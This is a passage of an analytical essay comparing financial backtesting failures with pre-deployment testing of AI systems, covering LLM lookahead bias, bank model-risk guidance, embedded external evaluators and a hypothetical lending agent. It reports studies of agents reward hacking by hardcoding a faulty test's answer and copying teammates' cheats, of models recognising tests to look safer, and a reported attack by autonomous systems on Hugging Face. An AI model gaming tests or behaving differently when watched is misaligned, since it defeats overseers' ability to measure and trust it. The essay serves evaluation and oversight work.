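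Liu then divided the strategies by how well others of the same type had done before the launch. In the fifth launched after the weakest conditions, returns improved by about 0.8 percentage points. In the two fifths launched after the strongest, they fell by about 3.5 to 4.5 points. Institutions that launch a product after a good run for its type are therefore showing clients a backtest from unusually favourable years, which can mislead even if nobody overfitted the strategy.

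Liu also concludes that most of the information in a backtest reflects shared market conditions, but the evidence for this is weaker. A strategy whose backtested return was 10 points higher earned 1.4 points more after launch, but only 0.3 points more relative to its peers. However, both estimates already compare strategies of the same type launched in the same year, which removes much of the shared market effect. Liu also adjusted returns for volatility only in the first estimate, so part of the difference may come from the change of units. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data.

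Funds open to ordinary investors show the same drop. "Smart beta" funds weight shares by a rule instead of by company size. InvestmentNews' *Smart-beta funds don’t live up to the backtesting* reports that their strategies beat the market by 2.77% a year before the funds were listed. After listing, they trailed it by 0.44% a year after fees. The researchers behind those figures blamed data mining, or picking the luckiest result.

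### Renaissance Technologies in 2020

A market change in 2020 hurt some of the most experienced quantitative investors. Renaissance Technologies managed about $75 billion, some of it in funds for outside investors. Its Medallion fund is open mainly to employees and their families.

| Renaissance fund | Return in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Institutional Equities (RIEF) | −19% |
| Institutional Diversified Alpha | −32% |
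| Institutional Diversified Global Equities | −31% |
| Medallion | +76% |

BNN Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm's Rotten Run of Results* (2021) reports that RIEF lost 14% during the crash in the first quarter of 2020, when the S&P 500 lost almost 20%. Most of the fund's underperformance against the market came in the recovery.

Renaissance told clients that its funds had too little protection against falling prices in March 2020 and, because its models had "overcompensated", too much from April to June. The models estimated each share's beta, or sensitivity to the market. If such estimates lag, a fund can lose money in both the crash and the rebound. For example, a fund owns $100 million of shares with an estimated beta of 1.0, so it shorts $100 million of the market index. If the market falls by 20% and the beta turns out to be 1.3, the shares lose $26 million, the short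 position gains $20 million, and the fund loses $6 million. The fund then raises its estimate to 1.3 and shorts $130 million for every $100 million of shares. If the market rises by 20% and the beta returns to 1.0, the shares gain $20 million, the short position loses $26 million, and the fund loses another $6 million.

In a September letter reported by BNN Bloomberg (2020), the firm wrote that it was "not surprising" for funds that rely on models "trained on historical data" to perform abnormally in such an abnormal year. That is true but explains little, because every quantitative fund, including Medallion, relies on historical data.

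A December letter gave a different account, according to SWFI's *Could Jim Simons’ Renaissance Technologies Face an SEC Investigation?*. It called the results "terrible" but said that, based on the model, some periods just as bad were to be expected in a track record as long as the firm's. That is statistically possible. A fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has only a 2.3% chance of a ratio below −1.5 in any one year, but a 29% chance of at least one such year in 15. But the argument assumes that the model's estimate of its own risk is right, which a regime change calls into question.

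An investor told Institutional Investor that Medallion adapted faster because it held its positions for a much shorter time. It also used more leverage, which increased its gains as markets recovered (*Renaissance's Medallion Fund Surged 76% in 2020*). D.E. Shaw, another large quantitative firm, also "performed strongly" that year, according to BloombergQuint's *Renaissance Clients Exit After Firm's Anemic Run of Results* (2021), which gave no figure.

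These results show that some models based on past data remained useful in 2020. They do not establish that fast trading protects a fund from regime changes, and fast share-trading strategies were among the first to suffer in August 2007. Medallion differed from the outside funds in both leverage and holding period, and the same firm ran all four funds, so they are hardly independent cases. Journalists also report very good and very bad years more often than ordinary ones.

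### Language models that remember the test period

Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models to predict share prices from news and company reports. This creates a fault that earlier backtests did not have. A language model learns from text up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If the cutoff is in 2024 and the backtest covers 2020, the training text may describe what happened after the simulated trades. The model's predictions can then draw partly on that text, even if the analyst gives it only documents from before each trade.

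Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, review several demonstrations, including one in which a model reading transcripts of company calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk. In another, *The Memorization Problem*, models recalled exact values of share indices and economic statistics from before their cutoff, but none from after it.

The obvious test is to compare results before and after the cutoff. *Profit Mirage*, also in the review, ran this test on language models that make trading decisions and found that their Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after the cutoff.

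Memory may not explain all of that drop. The 215 bank strategies did not use language models, yet they lost 73% of their Sharpe ratio when they went live. Developers may have tuned a trading system on the earlier period, or the later market may have been harder to predict. The period after the cutoff is also usually short, and over six months the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is 1.4.

A cleaner test compares two models, only one of which was trained on later text, on the same dates and therefore in the same market. *DatedGPT* (2026) made this comparison with models trained on text up to successive yearly cutoffs.

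| Model | Sharpe ratio without later text | Sharpe ratio with later text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | 3.37 | 3.52 | 4% |
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 3.20 | 3.65 | 14% |
| PIT-4B-FT | 0.86 | 1.46 | 70% |

A fourth model, ChronoGPT, showed no such increase, but it performed poorly in both versions. In a separate study that Ren and colleagues describe, a later version of ChronoGPT had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without date restrictions. The restricted model achieved 54% to 62% of the others' Sharpe ratios without any knowledge of the future. The remaining 38% to 46% is an upper limit on the effect of memory, because the unrestricted models may also have been better at reading.

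The size of the problem varies widely. Some of the predictive power is real, but a backtest that doesn't account for the cutoff can overstate it by more than half.

Another approach estimates how likely the model is to have seen each outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) applied it to forecasts of corporate investment. Before the cutoff, forecasts were more accurate where the model had probably seen the outcome. After the cutoff, this link was no longer statistically significant, though the forecasts still had some predictive power. The remaining predictive power is the more useful finding. The disappearance of the link is weak evidence because the estimated chance of having seen the outcome was close to zero for every company after the cutoff, leaving almost no variation to test.

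### Remedies, and trading with real money

Neither telling a model to ignore later events in its training data nor hiding names and dates works reliably. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes the second approach as testing whether "blindfolded" models can still trade. In *The Memorization Problem*, models identified the hidden company names and dates from small clues. Hiding names can also change results for a reason unrelated to later events. Glasserman and Lin found that an older model, GPT-3.5, earned better simulated returns when they removed company names from headlines, apparently because its general associations with a company had interfered with its assessment of the news.

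Other methods try to measure the memory and subtract it. One of them, FinCAD, reduced inflated returns before the cutoff by up to 67%, according to Ren and colleagues. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) uses four checks on a model that forecasts currencies:

- It tests whether the model remembers when economic data came out.
- It compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 in the period after GPT-3.5's earlier cutoff.
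- It tests whether the model has memorised how economic data and later currency returns were related.
- It builds a portfolio purely from what the model recalls about past currency returns, and uses that as a benchmark.

The last check is the most direct. If the forecasts earn no more than the remembered returns would have, they are not evidence of skill. The comparison between the two models is harder to interpret because GPT-4o is also more capable.

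Training a separate model for each year removes the problem, as long as the dates on the text are right. This is expensive, and a firm cannot do it with a commercial model that it did not train. Such a firm has to rely on the period after the model's training cutoff, and that date may be uncertain. *HindsightBench* tested six models from 2026 and found that their knowledge ended three to six months earlier than their developers stated. The error is fairly harmless if a firm starts its test after the stated date, but it makes before-and-after comparisons less clear, because some months counted as "before" came after the model's knowledge ended.

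A language model that trades live cannot have memorized the outcomes of its trades. Several public competitions now let language models trade with real or simulated money. But a measured Sharpe ratio of 1 becomes significant at the 5% level only after about 2.7 years, even in a one-sided test, and developers replace their models much sooner than that. Ren and colleagues note that a vendor can also update a model while a firm is using it, so the version the firm tested may not be the one that trades.

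In competitions, too, the winning strategy may just be the luckiest. If ten models with no skill trade for six months, the winner should have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2.

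## What this implies for testing AI systems before release

AI developers also rely on tests, called pre-deployment evaluations, to decide whether and how to release a system. They usually give the system a fixed set of cases, such as coding problems or loan applications, and count how often it fails.

### Where the comparison with backtests holds

Backtests and AI evaluations are both used to predict future behaviour from a fixed set of cases, and both can mislead if later cases are different. Adding more cases of the same kind does not help much. Ten thousand questions put to an AI agent working alone cover only one way of working, just as a million loans from one housing boom cover only one set of market conditions. A developer who keeps adjusting a system until it passes the same test also has the same problem as a trader who backtests many strategies and picks the best one, which may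 only have been lucky.

Even a perfect score leaves room for many failures. If a system has no failures in $n$ independent cases, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A system that passes all 300 test cases could still fail about 1% of the time. If customers use it 100,000 times a month, that would be about 1,000 failures a month.

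AI systems are harder to test than a bank's VaR model. A bank learns every evening whether its loss exceeded its VaR, but there is rarely a daily count of an AI system's errors. Somebody has to notice each mistake, and a wrong answer can look much like a right one.

An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which the old share prices and loan records in a backtest cannot do. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of real cases, but recognises 80% of test cases as tests and handles all of those correctly. If it fails on 2% of the rest, its measured failure rate is $0.2 \times 2\% = 0.4\%$. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.4% more precise.

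In another respect, AI developers are better off than banks. They can run the same agent hundreds of times and change one sentence of its instructions, whereas nobody can rerun 2006 with more careful mortgage lenders. Developers can therefore test conditions that have not yet occurred, but only those that someone thinks of.

### US guidance on bank models

US bank supervisors set out general principles for testing models in April 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. Its main ideas also suit AI systems:

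- **Conceptual soundness:** Reviewers check whether the design, data and assumptions suit the model's purpose. At UBS, such a review might have questioned whether five years of data from a period of growth could show the risk of mortgage securities.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** The bank keeps checking whether the model still works as its customers, products and markets change.
- **Outcomes analysis:** The bank compares the model's outputs with what happened. A backtest is one form of this.
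- **Effective challenge:** Experts who did not build the model criticise it. They need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to get them fixed.

These principles had been in place for nine years by 2020, but they did not prevent that year's errors. Large banks' VaR models produced a burst of exceptions, and default models predicted a wave of missed payments that never came.

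On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. It keeps all four ideas but applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of default. In July the agencies were planning to ask for public comment on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's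 *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The combined effect seems odd, because a bank that replaces a scoring formula with an AI agent moves the decision outside the revised guidance, even though the agent is probably harder to test. This is an inference from the guidance's text, and other lending laws still apply to both the formula and the agent.

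### Testing on later cases

The record in finance strongly supports testing models on cases from a later period. In the studies by Yoshida and colleagues and by Rubachev and colleagues, testing on later data changed which models looked best. Both studies concern models that predict a number or a category, so applying their findings to agents built on language models is an inference, though nothing about the design of these agents suggests they would not have the same weakness.

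Splitting cases by date is not enough to test agents built on language models, because the model's training text may cover what happened next, as it did for some trading models. A lender's private loan files are unlikely to be in that text, but news about unemployment, car prices and failed employers probably is. For example, if a lender adjusts an agent's instructions using cases from 2023 and 2024 and then tests it on cases from early 2025, a model whose training text ends in June 2025 may already have been trained on news from the test period.

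| Test cases | Later than the cases used for adjustment? | Later than the training text? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from 2023–2024 | No | No |
| January to June 2025 | Yes | No |
| July 2025 onwards | Yes | Yes |

Only the test in the last row resembles real use, but it has the shortest record of repayments, so the lender has to choose between a realistic test and one with complete repayment data. Testing on a later period still doesn't protect the lender if that period is as calm as the earlier one.

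### Testing agents together

In August 2007, funds with good backtests lost money because other funds held the same shares. AI agents increasingly work in groups and read one another's output, so testing one agent alone can miss the effect of the others.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how large this effect can be. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code that returned the test's wrong answer.

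When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16. Each team shared a file showing what its members had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, at least one will cheat in 69% of teams, even though a 7% failure rate might seem tolerable for one agent. If the automatic check accepts that cheat, the other agents will see it.

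A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that the check would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. A developer could have found this problem by testing one agent with the team's exact instructions.

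A simple imitation of teamwork would have missed much of the remaining cheating. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat as an unexplained piece of code, the number that cheated rose only from 4 to 12 out of 60.

The effect also varied between models. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the file.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
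|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In a separate experiment, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so these results don't extend to every Claude model.

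Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the file did not say whether the check had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if the file marked it as accepted.

The 94% figure may not apply to other kinds of work, because Vaid wrote or planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and most of the agents ran on the same model. How far cheating spread also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Still, the experiments show that testing single agents can understate a team's failure rate by a factor of ten or more.

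### Comparing the test with real use

AI developers can check an evaluation against later results, much as banks check VaR:

1. Before release, the developer writes down the failure rate that the evaluation predicts for each kind of failure.
2. After release, reviewers examine a random sample of real cases.
3. The developer compares the two rates, for example with Kupiec's coverage test.
4. If they differ, the developer corrects the evaluation before using it on the next model.

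This comparison can expose a model that recognises tests, even if nobody knows how. In the earlier example, the evaluation predicted a failure rate of 0.4%, but the true rate was 2%, so the developer would expect 20 failures in 5,000 real cases and find about 100.

Reviewers have to read far more cases to detect rare failures. Suppose an evaluation predicts one failure in 10,000 cases, but the true rate is one in 1,000. Reviewers who read 1,000 cases have a 37% chance of finding no failures. They would have to read about 3,000 to bring that chance down to 5%. Automatic monitors can check more cases than people, but they miss some failures, so the developer also needs to know how many.

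Outside researchers are starting to examine how well developers' evaluations work. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026 studying whether the company's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or later models, under control. It will look for this both in evaluations and in OpenAI's own use of its models, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Finding such attempts in daily use but not in tests would be strong evidence that the tests were inadequate.

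The timing of a test also matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so such tests come too late for some risks. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research also points out that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model, and that models may recognise tests.

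Apollo Research runs such evaluations, so it has an interest in the argument, but the timing problem does not depend on who does the testing.

### Bringing in outsiders

UBS's internal auditors warned about its mortgage securities, but the bank did not act in time. Effective challenge requires people who can both find a fault and get it corrected. In autumn 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

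On October 15, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR would get "employee-like access" and publish its results (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

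METR published the first results of this access on November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Effective challenge should bring out disagreements like this one, in which an outsider who has seen much of the same evidence takes a different view of whether a warning is due.

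Readers cannot judge for themselves who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could have helped other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them depended on the missing evidence.

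OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the research company Goodfire, and the terms differ between them.

| Evaluator and company | People or duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but the company can remove sensitive findings |
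| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed rules | Can describe the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning and selected evaluations | The company can request removals, and results on internal-only models stay private |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access in September, but Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, objecting that evaluators could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive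 conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

By the standards of the bank guidance, the evaluators probably have the necessary expertise, but they are only partly independent. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. Both companies choose their own evaluators, and both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals.

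The weakest point is Transluce's limited authority. It can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full report, but the published terms give it no right to delay a release. When a VaR model fails the Basel backtest, the bank's capital requirement normally rises, whereas a critical report on an AI model has no comparable automatic consequence under these terms.

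Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, which may close some of these gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for raising serious concerns. A six-week visit followed by a report is closer to a single backtest than to the monitoring that banks are supposed to do.

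### A lending agent that passed its test

A hypothetical lender shows how these lessons would apply in practice. It makes 1,000 car loans a month, averaging $30,000 each, from 2,000 applications. Its staff spend half an hour on each application, at a cost of $30. An AI agent can read the same documents and make the decision for $5. In a test on cases from 2023 to 2025, the agent made few mistakes, and 3% of the borrowers it would have approved defaulted within a year, as predicted.

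Those three years included no US recession. The records also cannot show whether applicants the lender turned down would have repaid, so the test reveals little about those the agent would have accepted.

The following tests are inferences from the record in finance and from the AI studies. The costs are assumptions and include $5 for each application the agent assesses.

| Added test | What the lender does | Cost |
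|---|---|---|
| Later cases | Runs the agent on 2,000 applications from 2026, and staff recheck 200 on which it disagrees with the original decision | $16,000 |
| Severe conditions | Staff rewrite 300 applications to include job losses, paused debt payments or falling car prices, and the agent assesses them | $19,500 |
| Shared records | Runs 600 applications twice, the second time with a wrongly approved loan in the agents' shared notes, and staff read 200 results | $12,000 |
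| Trial on live applications | The agent assesses 6,000 new applications over three months while staff make the decisions, and staff recheck 600 disagreements | $48,000 |
| Outside review | An independent expert spends 200 hours on the agent and its tests | $60,000 |

The live trial is the best protection against an agent that recognises tests, because the applications are real and arrive in the usual way. But the trial cannot show how applicants will react to the agent, because its decisions do not yet affect them. Once the agent starts approving loans, car dealers and applicants may learn which wording makes approval more likely.

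After release, the lender needs thresholds set in advance. Suppose the agent decides a fifth of the applications and makes 200 loans a month. Staff reread 100 of its decisions each month, which costs $36,000 a year, and an analyst tracks missed payments for another $6,000. The table shows how often each threshold would cause an alarm in any one month.

| Signal | Normal rate | Alarm threshold | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of an alarm if the rate quadruples |
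|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in 100 decisions | 2% | 6 | 1.5% | 82% |
| Loans at least 30 days behind after three months, out of 200 | 1% | 7 | 0.4% | 69% |

These probabilities assume that cases are independent. In a recession, many borrowers would fall behind at once, and the second alarm could go off even if the agent were working well. The lender can distinguish a recession from a faulty agent by choosing at random which applications go to the agent and which go to staff. The economy is the likely cause if missed payments rise equally among loans approved by each, and the agent is the likely cause if they rise only among the loans it approved.

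The lender should also count borrowers who are officially up to date but have paused their payments, because much of the risk in 2020 was hidden among them. It can monitor the population stability index too, although a low value does not prove safety. It should keep unusual months in the record, unlike the exceptions that US regulators excluded in March 2020, even if it decides not to penalise the agent for them. One named person should have the authority to switch the agent off without first persuading the managers who want to expand its use.

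Limiting the agent to a fifth of applications is the most expensive precaution in the first year. The lender gives up $25 in savings on each of the other 1,600 applications a month, or $480,000 over the year. But suppose the default rate on the agent's loans turns out to be 12% instead of 3%, about the same proportional error as the subprime model made on loans from 2006. Suppose also that the lender loses half of each loan that defaults and takes five months to notice and stop.

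| | Agent decides every application | Agent decides one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made in five months | $150 million | $30 million |
| Extra losses from defaults | $6.75 million | $1.35 million |

The limit saves $5.4 million if the agent fails this badly. Leaving aside the harm to borrowers, it is worth its cost if the chance of such a failure during the year exceeds about 9%. A lender that thinks the risk is much smaller could raise the limit sooner, once the first few months of loans have a payment record.

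As a fallback, staff would decide all the applications again. This is easy while the limit is in place, because they still handle four fifths of them. If the agent later takes over completely, the lender could keep three trained people in reserve for about $324,000 a year. They could process only 900 applications a month, so the lender would have to lend less or use a simple credit-score rule for the clearest cases.

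With all these precautions, the agent would not pay for itself at first. The added tests and the first year of monitoring would cost $197,500, and the agent would save only $120,000 by deciding one application in five for a year. In later years, deciding all applications would save $600,000 a year, or about $234,000 after paying for monitoring and reserve staff. The lender will therefore be under pressure to drop the reserve staff, especially after a few quiet years.

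### Changes that nobody foresees

One objection is that no one can test for a change that no one has imagined, and the record in finance supports it. Neither share prices from before 2007 nor loan data from before 2020 contained an example of what came next. Even people who design severe scenarios often choose the wrong ones, as the Federal Reserve did for municipal bonds in its 2020 stress test.

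But limits on use and fast withdrawal do not require anyone to predict the cause of a failure. In the lending example, the limit saves $5.4 million whether the defaults come from a recession, a wave of forged documents or a faulty software update. The alarms count errors and missed payments, so they work even when nobody knows the cause. If a bank urgently needs an ordinary model before it has finished validating it, the SR 26-2 guidance similarly suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

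Withdrawal works only for harm that is slow or reversible. The lender can stop the agent today but cannot take back the loans it has already made. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies. Withdrawal can also cause harm if many firms do it at once, as the share sales of August 2007 did. If many lenders switched off the same agent in the same week, borrowers could find it hard to get a loan.

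The limit therefore has to be tighter where mistakes are harder to undo or take longer to appear. Three months is a long time to wait for a missed car payment to show up, but an agent that can send money or delete records may do damage in minutes. The lender would need to cap what such an agent can do before anyone checks, because an alarm would come too late.
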